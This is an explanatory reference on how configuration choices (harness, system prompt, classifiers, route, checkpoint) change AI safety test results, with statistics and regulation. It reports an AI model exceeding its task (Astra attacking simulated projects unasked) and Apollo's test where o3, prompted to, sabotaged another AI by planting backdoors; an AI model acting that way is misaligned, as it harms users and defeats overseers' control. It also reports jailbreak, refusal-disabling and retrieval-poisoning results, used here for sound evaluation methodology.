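An agent's results also depend on its scaffolding, or harness, the software between the model and the computer. Small changes to it raised o1's results in METR's tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against well-defended software with a research harness that could keep many lines of investigation going at once. The model sustained supervised investigations over several days, and its strongest runs produced credible leads on memory errors that an attacker might exploit. OpenAI does not report the same test with a simpler harness, so how much the harness contributed is unknown. OpenAI also warns that different scaffolding could bring out behavior that its tests missed.

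For a test of dangerous capabilities, the result with the best available harness matters most, because an attacker can choose whichever harness works best. A developer that tested only with a standard harness could find a model safely below a threshold that it would cross with a better harness.

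## How to tell whether configuration explains a gap

When a developer and an outside tester publish different figures for the same model, their configurations usually differ too. The developer can therefore nearly always blame an unwelcome result on a layer that the tester left out. To tell whether that layer caused the gap, a reader needs to know what else differed between the two tests and how large a gap chance alone would produce.

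### Explanations to rule out first

Two teams that test identical configurations can still report different figures. A reader with two conflicting numbers can check these explanations before turning to the configuration:

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | Run one team's prompts on the other team's configuration, or compare only the subjects that both covered |
| Different graders | Have one grader score both teams' saved answers |
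| Different attack effort | Compare success rates at the same number of attempts |
| Different dates | Compare the days on which the teams collected answers, not the days on which they published |
| Chance | Calculate how often equally safe models would produce a gap this large |

Prompt sets meant to measure the same thing can differ greatly. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts that a large jailbreak study had used as harmful requests. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The models in the jailbreak study had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without any jailbreak. A developer that tested the same models only on requests its policy forbids would probably report a much lower rate.

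Results on the same prompts show how much attack effort matters. The original study reported that Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, answered 31% of them on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times, unaltered, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% drew at least one answer that their grader counted as a success. That is close to the 88% that the best jailbreak reached in the original study, though with a different grader.

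The grader is often the cheapest explanation to check, because testers can grade saved answers again without going back to the model. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight graders from published studies to the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers also read every answer and found little difference between the models, with 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Two of the automatic graders disagreed about which model was safer:

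| Attack success rate on identical answers | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The moderation filter flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers that the annotator had not counted, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly ones that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The annotator's labels are a reference point, but they are one person's judgment and may be wrong. Under every grader, though, a second attack, which disables refusals inside the model, scored 58 to 91 points higher than the first. Changing the grader can reverse a gap of a few points but is much less likely to reverse one of 50.

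### Could the gap be chance?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o, out of 120 each. The usual test for two rates divides the gap by the amount that such gaps vary by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p is the rate for all the answers combined. The gap is 9.2 points, p is 115 out of 240 (47.9%), and the denominator is 6.4 points, so z is about 1.4. If the two models were equally likely to give harmful answers, a gap at least this large would appear in about 16% of such comparisons. The Center's ranking of the two models could therefore be due to chance, whichever route it used.

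The data fit anything from GPT-4o being worse by 3 points to GPT-5 being worse by 22, so this result does not show that the models are equally safe. It also does not weaken the separate finding that GPT-5 answered about half of these prompts harmfully, which has a margin of error of about 9 points.

The Center sent both models the same prompts, so a paired test might find more. A paired test ignores the prompts on which the models did equally well or badly. Let b be the number of prompts on which only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer, and c the number on which only GPT-4o did:

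z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

The totals give b − c = 11 but not b + c. If the models differed on 25 prompts, split 18 to 7, z would be 2.2 and the gap would probably be real. If they differed on 61, split 36 to 25, z would be 1.4 again. Landymore gives only the totals, so readers cannot run this test.

The gap between ChatGPT's API and its app is larger. Steel and colleagues ran 60 attacks on each and report success rates of 62% through the API and 38% in the app. Their English and French figures imply 37 successes through the API (20 in English and 17 in French) and 23 in the app (10 and 13). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time (z ≈ 2.6, p ≈ 0.01).

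That calculation treats the 60 attacks on each route as independent, but they were repeated tries at the same ten goals. If every attack had an independent 50% chance of success, three attacks on one goal in one language would have mixed results 75% of the time. ChatGPT's results were mixed only 35% of the time, so attacks on the same goal tended to succeed or fail together. By a rough calculation, the 60 attacks carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, which lowers z to about 1.8 and raises the p-value to about 0.07. Using the same goals on both routes strengthens the evidence, because differences in difficulty between goals partly cancel out. The gap is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.01 suggests.

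Even a tiny p-value would rule out only chance and leave the cause of the gap open.

### Changing one layer, then two

To find the cause, a tester changes one part of the configuration and keeps the rest of it, the prompts, the grader and the number of attempts the same. Alternating requests between the two configurations helps, because an unannounced update during the test then affects both.

Testing each layer once in this way can still mislead, because the effect of one layer may depend on which others are switched on. The invented example near the start of this reference assumed that the system prompt and the classifier worked independently. Suppose instead that the prompt prevents only answers that the classifier would have stopped anyway:

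| Invented figures: share of requests that end in a harmful answer | No system prompt | With system prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 20% | 12% | 8 points lower |
| With classifier | 2% | 2% | None |
| Effect of the classifier | 18 points lower | 10 points lower | |

A tester who starts with the bare model and adds each layer separately finds that the prompt removes 8 points and the classifier 18. Adding those reductions together would take the bare model's 20% rate to an impossible −6%. A tester who starts with the full product and removes each layer separately finds that the prompt removes 0 points and the classifier 10. Both testers measured correctly. The first result is useful to an app builder who has no classifier, and the second to a developer deciding whether its filtered app needs the prompt.

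Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. It can appear in percentage points even when the layers are independent, but comparing proportional reductions shows whether they overlap. In the earlier example, with independent layers, the prompt removed 8 points without the classifier and 0.8 points with it, but it cut the rate by 40% in both cases. In the new example, the prompt cuts the rate by 40% without the classifier and not at all with it, so the two layers do overlap.

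Real defenses also overlap. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about construction rules from a collection of documents in which an attacker has planted false passages. A layer that removes suspicious passages improved the result by 0.435 on its own, but by only 0.148 when a second layer was already checking the answers, because the first layer was removing the same false passages that the second would have had to reject.

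Five layers that can each be on or off make 32 configurations. A tester can run 12 instead: the bare model, the full product, the bare model with each layer added, and the full product with each layer removed. If a layer reduces the rate by about the same proportion in the bare model and the full product, its effect probably does not depend much on the other layers. If the proportions differ, the tester needs to run some of the remaining combinations. Measuring how much one layer changes another's effect, in percentage points, takes about twice as many prompts per configuration as measuring one layer's effect with the same precision, because the calculation combines four uncertain rates instead of two.

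In a two-by-two table of model and route, Steel and colleagues' ChatGPT results fill only two diagonally opposite cells, because the model and the route changed together. More data from those two cells wouldn't separate the effects of model and route, but the missing test of GPT-5.3-mini through the API would fill a third cell.

### Showing that two checkpoints are equivalent

Developers sometimes claim that a configuration change made no important difference, as OpenAI did when it applied an earlier checkpoint's results to the released o1. Failing to find a difference is not enough to support that claim, since a test with ten prompts would rarely find one even if it existed.

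*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes the standard alternative. The developer first declares a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new version is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than that. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

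For two checkpoints that really are the same, tested on separate sets of prompts, the number of prompts that each one needs is about:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ m²

Here p is the expected score and m is the margin. The 1.645 sets the 5% level, and the 1.282 gives the test an 80% chance of confirming an identical pair by allowing a 10% risk of failure on each side. Singh's formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives about 1,470 prompts instead of 2,030 in the first case below. With 1,470 prompts, the test would confirm only about 60% of identical pairs.

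| What the developer wants to show | Prompts needed for each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Both score near 95%, within 2 points | About 2,030 |
| Both score near 95%, within 1 point | About 8,140 |
| Both score near 50%, within 2 points | About 10,700 |
| Both score near 95%, within 2 points, when the true difference is 1 point | About 5,900 |
| Both score near 95%, within 2 points, same prompts, results differ on 4% of them | About 860 |

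The last row shows the benefit of pairing, in which both checkpoints answer the same prompts. Pairing replaces 2p(1 − p) with the share of prompts on which their results differ, which should be small for similar checkpoints. It is also a natural choice for a developer, who can run the same test on both versions.

Capability tests are often much smaller than this. If two checkpoints each solve about half of a set of 500 software problems, an unpaired test could confirm only that their scores are within about 9 points of each other. That margin is larger than the 8-point gain on SWE-bench Verified that followed o1's last updates.

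Testers also need to justify the margin they choose. A two-point fall in safe answers, from 95% to 93%, means 40% more unsafe ones. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a 10-point margin and found that all 12 models it analyzed performed equivalently in the two languages, although a paired test detected small differences for four of them. Both findings can be true because a real difference can be smaller than the margin. A 10-point margin would be useless for a model that gives unsafe answers 5% of the time, since it would allow that rate to triple.

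Two models can also get the same total score while answering individual questions differently. Singh studied compressed models, whose weights developers store less precisely to save memory and computing. Of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, 145 had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. If the same happens in safety tests, two checkpoints could both score 95% and fail on different requests. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none came with a numerical margin for a match declared in advance.

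### Testing which model an API serves

All of these comparisons assume that the tester knows which model answered. Companies other than the developer often host open models, and they may alter them to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that needs only the answers:

1. The tester sends the same prompts, several times each, to the API and to a reference copy of the model.
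2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character.
3. It then calculates a distance: the average similarity among the reference answers, plus the average similarity among the API's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero.
4. To see whether the distance could be chance, the test shuffles the answers between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart.

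In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected changes such as less precise weights 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 API services that nine companies offered for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They concluded that 11 did not match the weights Meta had published. All four of Perplexity's services failed and all four of Microsoft Azure's passed. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, as the paper discloses. All of Together AI's services passed.

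Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model such as GPT-5, but they can compare its API's current responses with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that is cheap enough to repeat every hour. The researchers sent each API a single letter, "x", and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of the reply. In more than four months of monitoring 189 services, they detected changes at a rate of 2.2 a year per service at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at another, Chutes. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned the probabilities the method needs.

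A failed identity test does not prove that the weights changed. As *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, an honest company may run the advertised model with its own temperature or default system prompt, and a comparison with a single reference setup confuses those choices with a substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often one audit raised an alarm after different changes:

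| Change behind the API | Share of audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Same model, temperature of zero | 60% |
| Same model, reasoning effort changed between minimum and high | 61% |
| Different model | 78% |

An alarm means that some part of the configuration probably changed, but the tester still has to find out which part. These tests also cannot easily show whether ChatGPT runs the same checkpoint as the API, because the app's system prompt alone could change the answers enough to raise an alarm.

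A safety score obtained through an unofficial reseller may describe a different model from the one the tester names. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Of the 24 models it tested from three of these services, 11 failed a check of whether their answers matched the advertised model. Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than those from the official API and sometimes nearly twice as high.

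### What outsiders cannot do without the developer

An outside tester can keep the prompts, the grader and the number of attempts the same, and can often request a dated version of the model through the API. Three other steps usually need the developer's help.

A dated model name identifies the checkpoint only if the developer keeps its promise not to change the model behind that name, and consumer apps may not offer dated versions. Steel and colleagues warn that an app's model, filters and routing can vary with the account, region, time of day and traffic. Repeating the test later does not restore the earlier configuration.

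Outside testers can switch off only some layers of a configuration. They can leave out their own system prompt but cannot remove ChatGPT's. They also cannot turn off a classifier that runs on the developer's servers, though AISI can under its testing agreements. Steel and colleagues could detect a filter in an app only when it visibly blocked a message. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes outside auditors as typically seeing only a fixed user interface, with no control over sampling and no access to internal logs.

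Steel and colleagues identified which models had answered by the names displayed in the apps. A tester cannot tell from those names whether a classifier passed a message to a safer model for one turn, or which system prompt was in place. Without the developer's logs, a tester cannot be certain which model wrote each answer.

The developer can do all three, and it can also run an outsider's prompts in the combinations missing from the table. When OpenAI objected that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had used the API, it could have sent the same 120 prompts to both models in ChatGPT and published the counts. To reliably detect a fall from 53% to 43%, OpenAI would have needed about 390 prompts per model in an unpaired test, or several answers to each of the 120 if it only wanted to know about those prompts.

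## Which configuration a safety number should describe

OpenAI's objection that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had tested GPT-5 through the API makes sense only if a safety figure should describe ChatGPT. Others want the figure to describe the weakest route an attacker could use, the bare model with its safeguards removed, or every configuration side by side. The choice matters most when results vary widely between configurations, as in the Canadian audit, where attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 38% of the time in the app.

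### The product as users meet it

Steel and colleagues, who ran that audit, argue that lawmakers should regulate the deployed product, including the company's choice of which model answers. Every protection around a model is optional, so a person gets only those active in the product they use.

Some sources of harm exist only in the product. An app that draws on weeks of stored conversations with a vulnerable teenager can deepen their dependence on it in ways that a single exchange cannot. The stored history also lets a regulator identify the user and check the record. Settings for minors also have to be tested in the app. Steel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and obtained a full suicide plan within 65 minutes.

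Other parts of the product involve people, and a test that grades a model's answers cannot detect, for example, that the company's threshold for reporting users to the police is too high. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations months earlier. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some urged the company to contact the police, but its leadership decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. OpenAI later lowered the threshold.

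Steel and colleagues also argue that competition corrects some mistakes but not others. A chatbot that refuses too much loses users to one that refuses less, while a chatbot that harms someone rarely loses that person as a customer, and often nobody else finds out. Lawsuits do put some pressure on companies to prevent harm. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a suit brought by a mother whose 14-year-old had spent months in a relationship with a companion chatbot before dying by suicide. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and only when somebody connects it to the product.

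Several papers support testing products. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that most safety tests grade isolated prompts and responses, although safety depends on who is using the system and why. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares current practice to a car safety rating based on one run under one condition and recommends testing deployed interfaces alongside APIs.

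However, a safety figure for a product goes out of date quickly. When Google replaced one Gemini Flash model with the next, the overall success rate of attacks through the API barely changed, but the rate in English rose from 57% to 77% and the rate in French fell from 60% to 47%. The newer model offered a crisis line or similar resource in 9 of 12 self-harm conversations, up from 2 of 12. Steel and colleagues conclude that safety duties should be continuous, with repeated independent audits.

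Their 38% for ChatGPT also does not describe what ordinary users experience. The attacking model played a determined user with some knowledge of how to get past refusals, and Steel and colleagues say that it does not represent someone naively asking for information. They tested the configuration that the public uses, but with an adversary's prompts, and a real adversary could have used the API instead of the app.

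### The least protected route

If ChatGPT's app resists an attack and the API does not, someone determined to misuse the model will use the API. On this view, the right figure for OpenAI's product line is 62%. Steel and colleagues themselves make part of this argument when they describe the API's safety as the floor for everything built on it, since companion bots, agents and other apps reach the same models through the API.

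"Floor" is a little too strong, because app builders can push safety below it with a system prompt that encourages harm. The API is also not always the weakest route. Claude and Gemini both did slightly worse in the app, so a tester has to measure the routes to learn which is weakest.

The highest of several measured success rates tends to overstate the true rate. Suppose five routes each have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester runs 60 attacks on each. Each measured rate will typically be off by about 6.5 points, and the highest of the five will average about 57.5%. The tester can correct this by running new attacks on the route with the highest measured rate and reporting only the new result.

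The opposite error comes from averaging over subjects before choosing the weakest route. An attacker can use one route for one request and another route for the next, so what matters is:

average over requests of (highest success rate on any route) ≥ highest average success rate on any one route

Across self-harm and cyberbullying, attacks succeeded in 11 of 18 runs against the older Gemini version (61%) and 10 of 18 against the newer one (56%). An attacker who could reach both would use the older version for self-harm and the newer one for cyberbullying, and would succeed in 16 of 18 runs (89%). Chance probably inflates that last figure, since each group had only 6 to 12 runs, but either version's average still greatly understates the risk of having both available.

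A tester also has to decide which routes to a model count as reachable for an attacker. An ordinary API account clearly does. A program for verified security professionals is harder to classify, because whether an attacker could get in depends on how well the developer checks applicants. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the least protected route is a copy on the attacker's own computer.

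Even a well-measured maximum is a poor guide to the harm most people encounter. A maximum of 62% doesn't mean that someone who uses only the ChatGPT app faces a 62% risk.

### The model without safeguards, pushed to its limit

In the o1 card, OpenAI writes that its dangerous-capability tests aim at the "worst known case" for risk before mitigations. It uses custom training, scaffolding and prompting to look for that case. The result shows what a model could do if every protection failed, and therefore how much the protections have to prevent. OpenAI's safety advisory group gave the safety-trained o1 the same risk ratings as the version without safety training, "to err on the side of caution".

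The card for o3 and o4-mini shows why the released version is a poor choice for this purpose. OpenAI asked the models long questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. The launch candidates consistently refused every step of operational planning, while the helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20% at every stage. On another test, about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing beat the median expert's score of 42%. A developer that tested only launch candidates, or only models without a browser, would have recorded no score above the expert median.

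The configuration with the most tools is not always the most informative. A model with a browser may look up an answer that it could not have worked out, so OpenAI plotted only results without browsing for its hacking challenges. That is the right choice for testing what a model can reason through. When a test is meant to measure how much a model would help an attacker, an answer found online may be just as useful, although a search engine might have provided it too.

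Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, had a more basic objection to the o1 tests. OpenAI had called its results a lower bound on the risks, but he wrote that judging whether a model is safe requires an upper bound, which the tests don't provide. OpenAI used the same language for o3 and o4-mini four months later.

No finite set of tests can fully meet this objection. If a model fails all of 100 tasks with one setup, its true success rate on such tasks with that setup is probably below 3%, which is a genuine upper bound. No calculation produces a bound for setups that nobody has tried. What a developer can do is leave room for them:

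measured score + largest gain expected from better elicitation < danger threshold

Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do. Estimates of how much it will raise a score have to come from experience, and past gains have been large. Giving GPT-5.5 five tries added about 24 points to its score on AISI's expert hacking tasks. OpenAI applied a kind of margin for such gains to o1 but did not publish a number for it. Its advisory group looked more closely when a score was approaching an indicator threshold as well as when it reached one.

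Developers can also give a model more help than an attacker would have. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on two simulated networks under three conditions: unaided, with a rough plan, and with partial code for the solution. Both models failed on both networks unaided and with the plan, but solved them fairly reliably with the code. Failing with the plan is better evidence of inability than failing unaided, because the result also applies to attackers who can supply such a plan themselves, though not to those skilled enough to write the code.

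Apollo Research's sabotage test of o3 also examined a worst case. Apollo's system prompt told o3 to sabotage another AI system, and o3 was able to do so, for instance by planting backdoors. OpenAI notes that the test measures o3's ability to carry out sabotage if it already has that goal, not its tendency to adopt the goal. The result therefore does not describe o3's ordinary behavior.

### Every configuration in a table

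A developer could avoid choosing one configuration by publishing results for all of them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) comes close to this position, arguing that testing before release should cover the full range of setups in which developers and app builders intend to use a model, not only the worst case. It also calls for each safety benchmark to be run in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, on the grounds that a score from only one form can't be interpreted.

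The paper deals mainly with systems in which one model call passes work to others. A safety instruction in the first call's system prompt may never reach the call that does the work. Auditors should therefore measure what share of the safety-critical instructions reaches the last step, and not assume that a model tested directly through the API will behave the same way inside such a system. According to the paper, vulnerability to these effects differs by an order of magnitude between models, so a correction measured on one model would not work for another.

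A full table has two practical problems, and the first is imprecision. A tester who runs 2,000 attacks on one configuration with a success rate near 50% gets a margin of error of about 2 points. If the tester instead spreads those attacks over the 32 combinations of five layers, each switched on or off, each configuration gets about 62 attacks and the margin grows to about 12 points. Steel and colleagues' audit divided its attacks into 140 combinations of goal, language, product and route, with up to three attempts in each. The average margin of error for a combination was ±0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

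The other problem is that readers cannot tell from a table which entry applies to them. A parent, an app builder and a security agency need different entries, and a developer can still put the most flattering one in its announcement. Readers also cannot calculate an average unless they know how much each configuration is used, which developers seldom publish. A table of a few configurations, chosen for their purpose and listed with their shares of traffic, would be more useful than a complete one.

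### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the idea behind most of these figures in *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, March 2024). They argue that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model, so with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about the model alone.

Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, is their clearest example. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They make a similar point about biological weapons. Most of what an attacker would ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help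 an attacker could not help biologists either.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection. They also accept that models should refuse to produce content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the image consented.

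Four recommendations follow:

- Defenses against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, as email scanners and lists of malicious websites do.
- Risk assessments should measure the additional risk from a model compared with existing models and other technology.
- Red teaming should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, since the answer to whether a model can be misused is always yes.
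- Outsiders should lead that red teaming, because a developer that built the strongest possible attack might have to admit that it was releasing a model it could not make safe.

The early-warning recommendation also requires testing the unprotected model. To learn what attackers will soon be able to do, testers have to run the model without refusals and with the best available tools, much as OpenAI tries to. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from OpenAI over who should run the test and what it is for. They would use the result to prepare defenses elsewhere, whereas OpenAI also uses it to decide whether to release the model.

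Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. A commenter on the original essay criticized it more narrowly, saying that it is about misuse and makes no convincing case about other risks, some of which developers can address in the model.

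Later evidence supports these replies on two points. In the Canadian audit, the same attack method nearly always failed against Claude through the API and usually succeeded against Gemini. The API may include some filters, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless safety training makes a substantial difference. Models have also begun to cause trouble without anyone misusing them. When GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its task, nobody had asked it to, so the problem was not that it didn't know a user's intentions.

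The essay also played down biological risk, arguing that the information was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. In the o3 card, OpenAI judged its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and by 2026 it was treating GPT-5.5 as High for that risk. The essay's point about context still holds, because a number for a model, or even for a whole product, doesn't reflect whether a hospital's email filter works or whether a laboratory supplier checks its customers.

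### Matching the configuration to the claim

The four positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Suppose, as an invented split, that 90% of the attacks on a ChatGPT model go through the app and 10% through the API. With the audit's rates, the average is:

0.9 × 38% + 0.1 × 62% = 40.4%

The highest rate on either route is still 62%. The 40.4% describes how often attacks succeed, given where attackers currently go. The 62% describes what any one of them could achieve by choosing the better route. Which of the two is closer to the real risk depends on how many attackers switch:

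| Share of attacks through the app (invented) | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 40.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 59.6% |
| None | 62.0% |

The weight given to each configuration should therefore depend on who causes the harm in question. For a teenager who drifts into a conversation about self-harm, the weights should reflect how ordinary users use the model, so the app counts most. For a person set on making a weapon, all the weight belongs on the weakest route, so the average equals the highest rate for any route. Steel and colleagues' rates come from determined attacks, so even the 40.4% would overstate the risk to ordinary users. Estimating that risk would require testing ordinary conversations in the ordinary app.

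Averages are especially misleading for rare, severe harms. If one person obtaining a working weapon design would be a catastrophe, it is not reassuring that 99% of users never tried to get one. A single success by any route disproves the claim that nobody can obtain it.

Measuring the risk from stolen weights requires a different test. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, system prompt or account monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. The helpful-only version with the best available scaffolding is the closest match to what the thief could run, and the released model's refusal rate is nearly irrelevant.

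| Claim | Configuration to test | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the app seldom meet harmful answers | The live app, with its usual mix of models and accounts, and ordinary conversations | Average weighted by use |
| Nobody can obtain this output from the developer | Every route an outsider can reach, including system prompts that encourage harm | Highest success rate for each request on any route |
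| App builders can rely on the model | The API with a short product description and no added filters | Rate with and without a recommended safety prompt |
| Stolen weights would not be dangerous | The model without safety training or safeguards, with the best tools | Highest score plus a margin |
| A safeguard works | The same configuration with and without it | Both rates, and harmless requests blocked |
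| The new model is safer than the old one | Both models in the same configuration | Difference on the same prompts |

Several disputes in earlier sections come from a mismatch between these columns. The Center for Countering Digital Hate made a claim about GPT-5 in ChatGPT but, according to OpenAI, tested the API. OpenAI based its conclusion that o1 was safe to release on a checkpoint that it did not release. By contrast, AISI's tests of Astra with the cyber classifiers off matched its claim, which was about the model's abilities.

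### What laws and reporting standards require

Some laws regulate models and others regulate products, and this largely determines which configuration a company has to test.

The EU AI Act has rules for both models and systems. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components, such as a user interface. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the models themselves, including through adversarial testing. Other duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a chatbot, apply to systems. Steel and colleagues describe the Act as regulating the deployed system with the model as one component, which fits the rules for systems but leaves out those for models.

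The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to specifying a configuration. Under its safety chapter, developers should cover the worst case by bringing out as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and the realistic case by matching the scaffolding and tools of the model's expected use.

California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played. The law doesn't specify which checkpoint, safeguards or reasoning mode those assessments should use. It's debatable whether an update like the one o1 received two weeks after its launch would count as a substantial modification.

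Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would regulate AI chatbots at the product level. According to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026), AI chatbot services would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully. They would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting crises, such as when a user intends to hurt someone. Those thresholds are the part of the product at issue after Tumbler Ridge.

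Under Canada's Bill C-34, companies would have to publish digital safety plans and submit them to a new Digital Safety Commission. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* says the plans must include risk assessments, descriptions of safety measures and assessments of their effectiveness. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* adds an evaluation of how well the safety features for children work. If the Commission takes "effectiveness" seriously, companies will need test results with each measure on and off, which only they can produce at present.

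The bill leaves much of the detail to later regulations. Mondaq's *Bill C-34* notes that the rules would apply only to services with a certain number of users, which the government has not set. A small companion app built on a large developer's API might fall below that number, even though the API gave the weaker protection in ChatGPT's case. The maximum fine would be 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses, and the bill had yet to pass the House and the Senate.

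Developers' own safety frameworks center on the model without its safeguards. OpenAI's o3 card was the first under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which requires OpenAI to assess whether a model reaches the High threshold for dangerous capabilities and, if it does, to write a separate report on its safeguards. Because o3 and o4-mini stayed below High, OpenAI did not have to write one. An understated capability score that put a model below High would therefore remove the requirement to show that its safeguards work.

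Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also rely on capability thresholds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* credits the developers' scaling plans, especially Anthropic's, with pioneering the use of scaffolds in dangerous-capability tests, and calls for the same care in ordinary safety benchmarks. Steel and colleagues point out that these frameworks cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not the everyday harms in Bill C-34. A company could follow its framework exactly and never set a limit on how often its chatbot helps a teenager self-harm.

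Reporting standards are more specific about versions than any of these rules. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state which model versions they tested, how those versions relate to the launched one, which safeguards were active, and how they tried to bring out the model's abilities. If OpenAI had followed a standard like that for o1, it would have published on launch day much of what it added two weeks later. AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, covers automated benchmark tests and leaves attacks by human experts to other documents.

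### What a report must state for others to check it

A figure can be checked if another team could rebuild the configuration and the test, or could at least see which parts it is unable to rebuild. The necessary facts fit on half a page:

| Fact to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The dated checkpoint, its relation to the released model, and the days on which testers collected the answers | Readers attribute an unfinished version's results to the released one, as with o1 |
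| Access route, account type, region and any memory or age settings | A free ChatGPT account mostly reaches a smaller model than a paid user may select |
| The full system prompt, or a statement that there was none | Nobody can tell who wrote SPLX's "basic" prompt, or which apps its scores describe |
| Each safeguard, on or off, and what happens to a flagged request | A product's hacking score may partly belong to a safer model that takes over |
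| Reasoning mode, sampling settings, tools, harness and limits on computing | A score from maximum effort passes for the default setting |
| Prompts, attempts per goal, grader and threshold for success | The same attack can score 96.0% or 2.7% |
| Counts as well as percentages, and how far repeated runs agreed | A gap of 11 answers in 120 looks like a firm ranking |
| The share of harmless requests that the model or its filters refused | A filter that blocks nearly everything looks safe |
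| The claim that the figure is meant to support | Readers take a worst case for an average, or the reverse |

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* proposes also measuring how the model reasons, which sources it cites and when it declines to answer, since two systems with equal accuracy can differ in all three.

Steel and colleagues' 38% figure for the ChatGPT app meets most of these requirements. They report the months of testing, the models that the app displayed and their shares, the attack method, the grader, the threshold and the number of attempts. They could not report the app's system prompt or hidden filters. Outside testers should list such settings as unknown, so that readers don't assume they were absent. OpenAI could supply these settings for those weeks from its own logs, along with the share of ChatGPT conversations that each model handled. The audit's two rates could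 then be averaged using those shares as weights.
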